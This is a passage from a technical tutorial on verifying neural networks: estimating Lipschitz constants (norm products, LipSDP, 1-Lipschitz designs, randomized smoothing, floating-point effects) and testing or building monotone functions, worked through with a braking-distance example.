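For positive inputs, the network's output equals 8v + 30t, so its true Lipschitz constant is √(8² + 30²), or about 31. The first layer multiplies the inputs by 8 and 0.3, so its norm is 8. The second layer has weights of 1 and 100, so its norm is about 100. The product of the two norms is about 800, almost 26 times the true constant. With two inputs, a full grid based on this bound would need about 660 times as many points as one based on the true constant.

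The product is so large because the first layer stretches changes in speed the most, while the second is most sensitive to the neuron for reaction time, so no single change in the input gets the full stretch from both. Rewriting the function as 8·ReLU(v) + 30·ReLU(t) leaves every output the same but lowers the product to 31, which matches the function's Lipschitz constant.

The error compounds with depth. If each of ten layers' factors is twice too large, their product is 1,024 times too large. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, prove that in very wide random networks without bias terms, the true Lipschitz constant grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the depth. Each square weight matrix in such a network has a norm of about 2.8, so ten extra layers multiply the product of the norms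 by about 33,000. These networks are untrained, and training can change the true constant.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

The difficulty already appears in a network with one hidden layer whose output is the sum of its neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x).

At any input x, the slope is the sum of the weight vectors aᵢ of the active neurons, those with aᵢ·x > 0. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) uses the fact that the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by summing a subset of all the aᵢ.

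To see why, let S be the longest sum. Every vector in the sum has a positive dot product with S, since removing a vector whose dot product was zero or negative would make the sum longer. Every vector left out has a dot product of zero or less, since adding one with a positive dot product would make the sum longer. At the input x = S, the active neurons are therefore exactly those whose vectors are in the sum.

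With weight vectors (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−2, 1), the longest sum of any subset is (−2, 5), with length 5.39. It includes (−2, 1) but leaves out the longer (3, 0), so picking the longest vectors first would not find it. A hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to check one by one.

Deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, even if each neuron has at most nine inputs. Known exact algorithms are faster when the network has few inputs, but Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, the exponent on the network's size in the run time must grow with the number of inputs. Finding the steepest slope is hard even though these networks are convex and their minimum is easy to find. The result concerns the worst case, and exact programs still work on some small networks.

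### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programs

LipSDP, a method from 2019, considers all the layers together. When the input changes by Δx, let Δzᵢ be the change in what neuron i receives and Δhᵢ the change in its output. For a ReLU, Δhᵢ always lies between 0 and Δzᵢ, so Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) is never negative. LipSDP looks for the smallest γ for which there are non-negative weights λᵢ such that

γ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ Σ λᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ)

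for all possible Δx and Δh, where Δy is the change in the network's output. Since the right-hand side is never negative for a real pair of inputs, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most √γ.

Both sides are quadratic, so the condition requires a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. Minimising γ under this condition is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle in polynomial time. For the two-neuron network above, the solution is γ = 964, and its square root is the true constant of 31.

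The bound can still be loose, because the condition lets every neuron's slope vary independently. Consider a zigzag that rises and falls with a slope of 1, turning at every whole number of m/s between 0 and 30. A network can produce it with 30 neurons:

ReLU(v) − 2·ReLU(v − 1) + 2·ReLU(v − 2) − …

The product of norms is about 59. LipSDP can't give a bound below 30, because its condition allows the 15 neurons with negative weights to be active while the others are off. This never happens in the real network, since a neuron that switches on at 5 m/s is active only when the neurons that switch on at lower speeds are active too.

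LipSDP is also hard to run on large networks because its matrix grows with the number of layers. *ECLipsE* (2024) splits the calculation into small problems and solves them layer by layer. In its tests on randomly generated networks, with a 15-minute cutoff, one version of LipSDP failed at 30 layers and a faster version at 50. ECLipsE's run time grew linearly with the number of neurons per layer. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) timed another variant on a laptop, for networks with up to 64 layers of 16 to 64 neurons.

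More recent methods are designed to avoid the large semidefinite program. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), several of them directly construct a solution that is valid but may not be optimal, while one called EP-LipSDP turns the task into an eigenvalue problem that gives the same optimal bound. But *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than multiplying the norms.

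### Constants for one region

Certifying a network around one input requires a Lipschitz constant only for that neighbourhood. For example, the surrogate that joins the car's seven checked stopping distances with straight lines has a maximum slope of 6.5, but its slope is at most 2.5 between 0 and 10 m/s, because the neurons that make it steeper at higher speeds output zero in that range.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses this effect. It works out which slopes each neuron can have within the given region and carries these forward layer by layer. The bound is proven, and the computing time grows linearly with depth. The smaller constant holds only inside the region, so the engineer can't use it to certify a ball that extends outside the region.

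In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) enclose a network's slopes in intervals and round the endpoints outwards. For networks with smooth activation functions, and for most ReLU networks, they prove that the bound can get as close to the true local Lipschitz constant as the user wants. Their method doesn't scale to large networks, but they argue that such methods are needed to check faster ones.

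### Networks built to have a constant of 1

An engineer can also build a network with a known bound on its Lipschitz constant, rather than analyse a finished one. If every weight matrix has a norm of at most 1 and the activation functions are 1-Lipschitz, the whole network has a constant of at most 1, whatever its depth. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, as a rotation does.

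*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) sorts the designs by how they enforce the limit. Some add a penalty to the training loss, which pulls the matrices towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. Others compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives a valid matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. In a third group, the optimiser moves only between orthogonal matrices.

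A constant of 1 doesn't in itself make a classifier robust. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant would achieve the same without changing any prediction. What matters is the size of the gap between the two highest scores relative to the constant. Let F be the vector of scores, with constant L, let A be the class with the highest score, and let B be any other class. The difference F_A − F_B can change at most √2 times as fast as the score vector, because the fastest way to close the gap is to lower one score and raise the other equally. The predicted class is therefore the same for every input closer than

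r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

If the two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.4 and L is 1, the margin rule gives a radius of 0.49. It needs only one evaluation of the network.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same image. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but it disappeared within a distance of about 0.07 of the image. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. Engineers therefore train constrained networks with a loss that rewards a large gap. A stronger reward increases accuracy at large radii but reduces it on unaltered images.

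The constraint can prevent a surrogate from fitting well. Between 20 and 30 m/s, the car's stopping distance rises by 60 m. A network with a constant of 5 can rise by at most 50 m over that range, so it must be wrong by at least 5 m at one end. The engineer has to allow the network a constant of at least 7, for instance by multiplying the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by 7.

### How much accuracy certified networks keep

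Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a given size. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports it for networks without convolutions that were trained for certification.

| Data | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.4% |
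| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 71.9% | 62.7% |

The image radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.141 can alter one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by less than one step each.

Attacks showed that at least 33.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images were not robust at this radius. For another 20.5%, Murray found neither a certificate nor a successful attack, which suggests that the bound on L was too loose. Ordinary accuracy was also low, at 57.7%, while unconstrained convolutional networks exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. Part of the difference comes from the simpler architecture.

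Larger constrained networks perform better. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scale them to between one and two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. They update orthogonal matrices directly and replace convolutions with shifts of the image. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wraparound edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. They report higher ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy at a radius of 1 up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz-based networks.

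The best method also depends on how the engineer measures distance. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) develops a rival approach for ReLU networks, but describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 when every colour value may change by up to 8/255.

More training data helps too. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 50 points would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much data, so adding data alone is an inefficient way to close the gap.

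### Certifying a vote over noisy inputs

Randomized smoothing produces a function with a known Lipschitz property from any classifier, even a black box. The engineer makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each component of every copy, runs the classifier on the noisy copies and takes the most common answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x receives class A. Although the classifier's output may change abruptly, p changes gradually with x because the noisy copies of nearby inputs have nearly the same distribution.

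To find out how fast p can fall, consider every classifier that assigns class A to a share p of the noisy copies of x. When x moves by a distance r, p falls the most for a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the movement. Let Ψ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The plane then lies σ·Ψ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of the movement, and after the move it is r closer. The new probability is

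Ψ( Ψ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

For any other classifier it is at least this high. The transformed probability Ψ⁻¹(p) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the original classifier. Class A keeps more than half the votes as long as r is less than

σ · Ψ⁻¹(p).

If the engineer also has an upper bound q on the probability of the second most likely class, the same reasoning gives a radius of (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q)).

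She doesn't know p exactly, so she needs a lower bound from samples. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies receive class A. By the zero-failure bound, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies receive class A, the radius is 1.91. Doubling the radius from 1.23 to 2.46 would take about 16.5 million copies, all receiving class A.

The confidence applies to each input separately, so among 10,000 certificates at 99.9% confidence, up to about ten could be wrong on average. The deployed system must also use the vote, so it runs the classifier many times for every answer. The classifier usually has to be trained on noisy inputs as well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 60.4% with such training and 12.8% without it, for a version of smoothing that uses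 another type of noise.

The same paper replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. When distance is measured as the sum of all changes to an image, it reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier method listed. Certification was nearly ten times faster. A network is not linear, so these results are proofs about the network only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

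Smoothing certifies the majority vote over noisy inputs, not the original function. Suppose a classifier reports whether the altered car, with the bump at 27 m/s, stops within 125 m. At 27 m/s with noise of 1 m/s, about 87% of the noisy speeds fall outside the narrow band of failures, so the vote is "within the limit", with a certified radius of 1.1 m/s. But the car needs 129.9 m to stop from 27 m/s.

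### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain attention layers, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded domain. Attention replaces each token, a vector representing a piece of text, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights grow exponentially with the dot products between tokens. Changing one token therefore changes the weights, which can change the average more when the other tokens are larger.

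A case with three one-dimensional tokens, x, t and −t, shows this. If all the layer's weights are 1, the new value of the first token is

(x·exp(x²) + t·exp(xt) − t·exp(−xt)) / (exp(x²) + exp(xt) + exp(−xt)).

At x = 0 this has a slope of (2t² + 1)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and keeps growing with t. If the size of the tokens is limited, so is the slope. Many transformers rescale their tokens with layer normalisation, but Brau and colleagues point out that this step's own sensitivity is unbounded when a token's components are nearly equal.

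In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation, divided the attention dot products by a larger number than usual and limited the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. They then calculated how large the token vectors could become in each layer and used those limits to bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The table shows results for 145-million-parameter networks that predict the next token of internet text.

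| Network | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit on the weights | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Looser limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Loosest limit | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Standard network | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for certification. Even with a gap of 10 between the two highest scores, the certified radius would be less than 10⁻²⁶³. Neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the certified ball around a typical input would contain no other input that a computer could represent.

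The true constant may be far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in the network with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ and 148,480 in the standard one. Newhouse and colleagues also found that their modified network trained stably with limits on its weights but diverged without them. The limits can therefore help training even when the resulting bound can't be used to certify anything.

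The limits reduce accuracy much less in smaller networks. On CIFAR-10, a simple network with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and one with a bound of 7,618.8 both reached about 45% accuracy, but the first resisted attacks better. A small transformer with a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy.

### Text has no obvious distance

Even a small Lipschitz constant is useful only if inputs that are close together should produce similar outputs. For the car, a slightly higher speed should mean a slightly longer stopping distance. Text has no obvious measure of closeness. "The brakes are safe" and "the brakes are unsafe" differ by two letters but have opposite meanings. "Nothing is wrong with the braking system" is similar in meaning to the first sentence but shares few of its words.

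One option is to count edits. Brau and colleagues describe a classifier with a certificate that its answer won't change under up to a given number of character or token insertions, deletions and replacements. This makes sense for misspellings that don't change the correct answer. But for a classifier that judges whether a report describes safe brakes, a certificate covering two character insertions would be a defect, because changing "safe" to "unsafe" should change the answer.

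Another option is to measure distance between token vectors. These vectors form a finite set, so a small ball around one of them may contain no others. In that case, a certificate for the ball covers only the original text.

### When the computer rounds

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds after nearly every operation. As in Goodfellow's staircase from the previous section, rounding can make the output jump between two inputs that are almost identical. The deployed network therefore doesn't satisfy the Lipschitz bound calculated for its weights.

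Murray tested whether the caution built into Lipschitz certificates makes up for this. His certifier, which he and two colleagues had formally verified earlier, calculates with exact fractions. For three ordinary image networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, he found pairs of inputs that violated a certificate, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, he found no false certificate on any test image.

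He then altered the networks in a way that an attacker with access to the weights could. He added a large constant, one million for the MNIST network, to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost completely, and added constants don't affect the Lipschitz bound. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.72 and subtracting it again gives 0.75.

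The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. He found 204 such cases for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10. His search could have missed others.

His repair keeps the Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic and adds a separate allowance for rounding. He bounds the rounding error layer by layer, including the amplification of errors from earlier layers. He also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. Let m be the computed gap between the highest score and another score, and let K be a Lipschitz constant for this gap. The new check requires, for every other class,

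m − K·r − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at the tested input, and E₂ bounds that error at every input within the radius r. The proof uses E₁ to bound the exact gap at the tested input from the computed one, the Lipschitz bound to extend this to the other input, and E₂ to bound the computed gap there.

The new check rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 95.2%, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10 mainly because the images' values are large relative to the radius, and rounding errors grow with the values. Measuring the network's behaviour in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment tightened the allowance for rounding error and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%.

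Each check takes a few milliseconds. The method covers networks with fully connected layers and activation functions that need no rounding, such as ReLU. It certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

Rounding in the certifier can also cause errors, as can stopping a calculation early. Power iteration, a common way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Murray instead uses Gram iteration, which approaches from above. It starts with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing a matrix A with AᵀA squares the spectral norm, so after k such steps, the 2ᵏ-th root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the original matrix's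 spectral norm. For a 100 by 100 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, the bound falls from 10 to 1.07 after five steps and 1.0006 after twelve. Computing the norms for the CIFAR-10 network while accounting for rounding errors took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours in exact fractions.

### A constant for the network is not a constant for the car

If the network is itself the target function, as with a classifier or a controller, the engineer needs the constant computed from its weights. Even then, a certificate shows only that the output is stable, so a classifier that is wrong at the tested input gives the same wrong answer throughout the certified ball.

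If the network is a surrogate, its Lipschitz constant gives no information about the function it imitates. The original car and the altered one gave the same seven stopping distances, so the same training procedure would produce the same network, and therefore the same constant, for both. To bound the surrogate's error between the checks, the engineer also needs a constant for the car, which she can't get from the network's weights.

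## How can one know that a function is monotone?

Monotonicity has no constant to estimate. A function is monotone if it keeps the order of its inputs everywhere, so two evaluations can be enough to show that it isn't. If x ≤ x′ but f(x) > f(x′), the function is not monotone, and no later measurement can change that. Correctly ordered pairs can't prove that it is monotone unless the engineer has checked every input, because the function could rise and fall again between two checked inputs.

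Suppose a car brakes at 5 m/s² if the driver starts braking at 28 m/s or more, and at only 3 m/s² otherwise, and keeps that deceleration until it stops. From 30 m/s it needs 30 + 900/10 = 120 m, as before. An engineer who assumes monotonicity checks only this speed and certifies that the car always stops within 125 m. But from 27.9 m/s the car needs 27.9 + 778.41/6, or about 158 m. It exceeds the limit at all speeds between 24.6 and 28 m/s, which is 11.5% of the range from 0 to 30 m/s.

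One more check at 25 m/s would have given 129.2 m, disproving both the limit and the assumption. The corner rule makes such checks unnecessary only if its assumption is true, so a few are still worth making. If each measurement can be wrong by up to α, a drop between two measurements disproves the assumption only if it exceeds 2α.

### What a monotonicity tester can show

Property testing is a branch of computer science that studies how many evaluations it takes to distinguish functions with a property from functions that are far from having it. A function is ε-far from monotone if every monotone function differs from it on more than a fraction ε of the domain. *Testing Monotonicity* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1999) requires a tester to accept every monotone function and reject every function that is ε-far from monotone, each with probability at least 2/3. The tester may give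 either answer for a function that is neither monotone nor ε-far from monotone.

Making the car with two braking modes monotone requires changing its stopping distance for at least 6.7% of speeds, so a tester with ε = 5% will probably reject it. If the bump at 27 m/s from the first section shrinks to a radius of 0.001 m/s but stays 30 m high, changing the stopping distance for about one speed in 15,000 is enough. A tester with ε = 1% can accept this function even though it reaches 129.9 m. Acceptance therefore limits how common exceptions to monotonicity are, but not how large, so it can't replace the assumption in the corner rule.

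Goldreich and colleagues propose a tester for functions with n on/off inputs and a yes/no output. For example, the inputs could record which components of a machine are broken, and the output whether the machine fails. The function is monotone if breaking another component never repairs the machine. The tester picks a random combination of broken components and one random component, then evaluates the function with that component working and with it broken. It rejects the function if the machine fails when the component works but runs when it is broken. It repeats this on the order of n/ε times.

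To see why this is enough, suppose that a share p of these neighbouring pairs is in the wrong order. One can repair the function one component at a time by swapping the two outputs of each wrong pair that differs in that component. Goldreich and colleagues prove that swaps for one component never increase the number of wrong pairs for another, so components already in order stay in order. After all n components are repaired, the function is monotone, and the number of changed outputs is at most twice the original number of wrong pairs. There are n·2ⁿ⁻¹ neighbouring pairs, so the repair changes at most a share p·n of all outputs. If the function is ε-far from monotone, p·n must exceed ε, so a random pair is in the wrong order with probability greater than ε/n.

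The machine has 60 components and about 10¹⁸ combinations. If the function is ε-far from monotone, with ε = 0.2%, checking 90,000 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding a violation.

The engineer has to choose these pairs herself. If she has only records of random combinations, Goldreich and colleagues prove that she needs on the order of √(2ⁿ/ε) records when ε is small, or roughly 24 billion in this example. She needs so many because two combinations are comparable only if one contains every broken component of the other, and with 60 components this is true of about one random pair in 16 million.

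Later testers also compare combinations that differ in many components. The best one known, by Khot, Minzer and Safra, needs a number of evaluations that grows roughly like √n for a fixed ε. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries* that no tester can do much better, even if it chooses each combination based on earlier results. They construct two families of random functions, one always monotone and the other often far from monotone. In the second family, a single hidden component decides the output in many small regions of the domain. To distinguish the two families, a tester must change that component while staying inside one region, but changing many components at once usually takes it outside.

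For numerical inputs, comparing only neighbouring values is not enough. If the engineer checks the car with two braking modes at steps of 0.01 m/s, only one of the 3,000 neighbouring pairs is in the wrong order, the one at 28 m/s, but two speeds drawn at random from the whole range are in the wrong order 2.1% of the time. *Improved Testing Algorithms for Monotonicity* (Dodis, Goldreich and colleagues, 1999) gives a tester for functions on a grid. The number of evaluations it uses grows like n/ε times the logarithm of the number of values per input times the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. For 64-bit numbers, each logarithm is only 64.

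### Testing a Lipschitz bound

Jha and Raskhodnikova (2013), in *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy*, first studied the same question for Lipschitz functions. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it satisfies a given Lipschitz bound, and the problem is NP-hard for logic circuits. A tester avoids this difficulty because it gives a weaker answer. For a function with one input that takes n values, their tester needs on the order of (log n)/ε evaluations. For a function with d on/off inputs and outputs 0, 1 or 2, it needs on the order of d/ε, and they prove that every tester needs at least on the order of d evaluations in this case.

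These testers may reject a function that is Lipschitz except at a few faulty values. A tolerant tester must also accept functions that are close to having the property, which is much harder. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) presents the first nontrivial tolerant tester for the Lipschitz property of functions with d on/off inputs, and the number of evaluations it needs grows exponentially with roughly √d.

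Jha and Raskhodnikova also describe a way to enforce the bound with a local filter, which sits between the function and its user. When the user asks for the value at x, the filter evaluates f at a small set of points and returns g(x), where g is a Lipschitz function that equals f if f was already Lipschitz. For d inputs with n values each, the filter needs on the order of (log n + 1)ᵈ evaluations per request, which is about a dozen for one input with 3,000 values but about four million for six such inputs. The guarantee covers only the corrected output g, so a filter can repair a program's output but can't change a physical quantity such as a car's stopping distance.

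### Deriving monotonicity from physics

For a physical system, the engineer can try to derive monotonicity from how the system works. Suppose that a car's deceleration a(u) depends only on its current speed u. A car braking from 30 m/s slows to 27.9 m/s at some point, and from then on it behaves exactly like a car that started braking at 27.9 m/s. It has already travelled some distance by then, so it needs more distance in total. With a reaction time t, the stopping distance is

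D(v) = t·v + ∫₀ᵛ u/a(u) du.

Both terms grow with v as long as the deceleration is positive, so the engineer doesn't need to know its value at any speed.

The car with two braking modes violates the premise. If it starts braking at 30 m/s, it is still braking at 5 m/s² when it reaches 27.9 m/s, but if it starts at 27.9 m/s, it brakes at only 3 m/s². If the mode instead depended on the car's current speed, stopping from 30 m/s would take 172 m. The function would then be monotone, and the check at 30 m/s would give the correct maximum.

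The derivation replaces a question about every speed with one about the brakes, which the engineer can answer from the design. It also requires that the reaction time not fall too quickly as speed rises. If she learns about the switch at 28 m/s, she can still use monotonicity on each side of it. The stopping distance is at most 158.7 m below 28 m/s and at most 120 m at or above that speed.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, assume monotonicity for systems whose equations they don't know. They argue that an engineer can often infer it from physical laws or the system's structure, as in traffic networks, chemical reactions and supply chains. They also note that many important systems are not monotone, because some of their parts compete with or inhibit others.

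### Shorter tasks that finish later

Familiarity with a system is not enough to show that it is monotone, even when monotonicity seems obvious. In 1969, the mathematician Ronald Graham showed that, under a common scheduling rule, a project can finish later when every task takes less time or when more people work on it.

In his example, nine tasks take 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 hours. Task 9 can't start until task 1 is finished, and tasks 5 to 8 can't start until task 4 is finished. A free worker always takes the lowest-numbered task that is ready.

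| Case | Task 9 starts after | Project finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| Three workers, every task one hour shorter | 5 hours | 13 hours |
| Four workers, original task times | 6 hours | 15 hours |

With three workers and the original times, task 1 ends after 3 hours. Tasks 5 to 8 are still waiting for task 4, so a free worker starts the long task 9 immediately. If every task is one hour shorter, tasks 1 and 4 both end after 2 hours. The three workers then take tasks 5, 6 and 7, and task 9 has to wait. Adding a fourth worker causes a similar delay because task 4 finishes earlier.

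An engineer who tests this schedule with the longest task times measures 12 hours, but the schedule can take longer when tasks are shorter. She can still prove a limit from the scheduling rule. There is a chain of tasks, each waiting for the one before it, such that whenever one of the three workers is idle, another is working on a task in that chain. No chain takes more than 12 hours, and at most two workers are idle at once, so idle time adds up to at most 24 hours. The tasks take at most 34 hours of work in total. Three workers therefore finish within (34 + 24)/3, or about 19.3 hours, however much shorter the tasks become.

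Graham proved a general version of this limit. With m′ workers and equal or shorter tasks, the project takes at most 1 + (m − 1)/m′ times as long as it did with m workers. One test therefore bounds the finishing time over the whole domain, even though the finishing time isn't monotone.

The engineer can also change the rule so that monotonicity holds. Suppose each worker keeps the tasks he had in the 12-hour schedule, in the same order. Each task then starts as soon as the last task it waits for has finished. The project's finishing time is computed from the task lengths using only additions and maxima, neither of which can fall when an input rises. With every task one hour shorter, this schedule finishes after 10 hours.

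### A cache hit that costs time

Processors that rearrange instructions have the same problem. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. An access to data in the cache is a hit, and one that has to go to the slower main memory is a miss. Lundqvist and Stenström showed in 1999 that when a processor runs instructions in whatever order they become ready, a hit can lead to a longer run than a miss. Analysts therefore can't find the longest time a program can take on such a processor by treating every uncertain access as a miss, as they had assumed they could.

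In a small example, one arithmetic unit has to execute instructions B and C. B takes 4 cycles and needs data from memory, while C takes 1 cycle and is ready at cycle 2. A different unit then needs 10 cycles for instruction D, which uses the result of C. On a cache hit, the data arrive at cycle 1, so B occupies the arithmetic unit until cycle 5. C runs next, and D ends at cycle 16. On a miss, the data arrive at cycle 8, so C runs first and finishes at cycle 3. D ends at cycle 13, and B runs from cycle 8 to cycle 12, so all three instructions finish 3 cycles earlier than on a hit.

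An analysis that checks only the miss would therefore report 13 cycles when the program can take 16. Checking every combination of hits and misses is safe, but the number of combinations doubles with each uncertain access. Lundqvist and Stenström proposed changes to the program's code that prevent such anomalies.

Another solution is to design the processor so that later instructions can never delay earlier ones. In 2018, Hahn and Reineke presented such a processor core, called SIC, which uses all its shared resources strictly in program order. They proved that it has no timing anomalies, so an analyst can safely assume a cache miss whenever she is unsure. The drawback is that the processor sometimes waits when it could have worked on a later instruction.

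### Building monotonicity into a network

Engineers can make a neural network monotone in the same way as the fixed schedule, by using only operations that preserve order. These include multiplying by a non-negative weight, adding, and applying a non-decreasing activation function. A network built only from these operations is monotone whatever non-negative weights it learns in training. The majoring-point method uses such networks for this reason.

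Rounding can break a Lipschitz bound, but it doesn't break this guarantee. Rounding to the nearest representable number never reverses the order of two numbers, so the network stays monotone on a computer if the additions always happen in the same order and the software's version of the activation function is monotone.

However, the constraint can exclude too many functions. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that non-negative weights with ReLU can produce only convex functions, whose slope never falls as the input rises. Such functions can model the car's original stopping distance, which gets steeper with speed, but not the probability that a collision is fatal, which rises steeply at some speeds and then levels off near 1.

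Activation functions that level off on both sides, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, remove this limit. But they are nearly flat over much of their range, which slows training, and they keep the network's output within a fixed bound. Sartor and colleagues prove that activations that level off on only one side are enough if that side alternates from layer to layer. ReLU is flat on the left, and its mirrored version, −ReLU(−x), is flat on the right. Together they can form a steep ramp between two flat parts, and a four-layer network can combine such ramps to approximate any monotone function.

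Requiring all weights to be zero or negative has the same effect. Each layer then reverses the order, so an even number of layers restores it, and the sign changes turn every second ReLU into its mirrored version. Their final design lets training choose the signs. A layer with weights W computes

W⁺·σ(x) + W⁻·σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones and σ is the activation function. In the second term, σ(−x) falls as x rises and the negative weights turn this into a rise, so both terms are non-decreasing.

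Min-max networks, an older design, compute groups of linear functions with non-negative weights, take the largest value in each group, and output the smallest of these. They can approximate any continuous monotone function. Alavi and colleagues introduce another design, Max-Monotone Networks, and prove that it can approximate monotone functions.

In many applications the output should be monotone in only some of the inputs. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a design by Runje and Shankaranarayana in which the user marks which inputs should raise the output and which should lower it. The network fixes the signs of the first-layer weights for those inputs and leaves the signs for the other inputs free.

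### The effect on accuracy

Sartor and colleagues compare monotone designs on standard data sets. The table shows results for predicting loan defaults, heart disease, the fuel economy of cars, and reoffending by criminal defendants in the COMPAS records. In each data set, the prediction must be monotone in two to five of the inputs.

| Design | Reoffending: accuracy | Loan default: accuracy | Heart disease: accuracy | Fuel economy: squared error |
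|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 10.31 |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 10.14 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 8.37 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 7.34 |

The choice of design hardly matters for loans but makes a large difference for heart disease. All the designs compared are monotone, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the monotonicity constraint itself reduces accuracy.

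How much accuracy a monotone network loses depends on the function. If the function is monotone, a large enough network of a suitable design can approximate it as closely as the engineer wants. If the function falls by h between two inputs where it should rise, every monotone network must be wrong by at least h/2 at one of them. The stopping distance of the car with two braking modes drops by 52 m at 28 m/s, so any monotone surrogate for it is wrong by at least 26 m near that speed. Checking that the surrogate is monotone would not reveal this error.

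### Verifying a trained network

An ordinary network can also turn out to be monotone. The network 2·ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 10) has a negative weight, but its slope is 0 for negative v, 2 between 0 and 10, and 1 above 10, so it never falls. To make monotonicity more likely, engineers can penalise negative slopes during training, as Polo-Molina and colleagues did before certifying their networks with LipVor. A penalty at the training points does not guarantee monotonicity at other inputs, so the trained network still has to pass a verifier.

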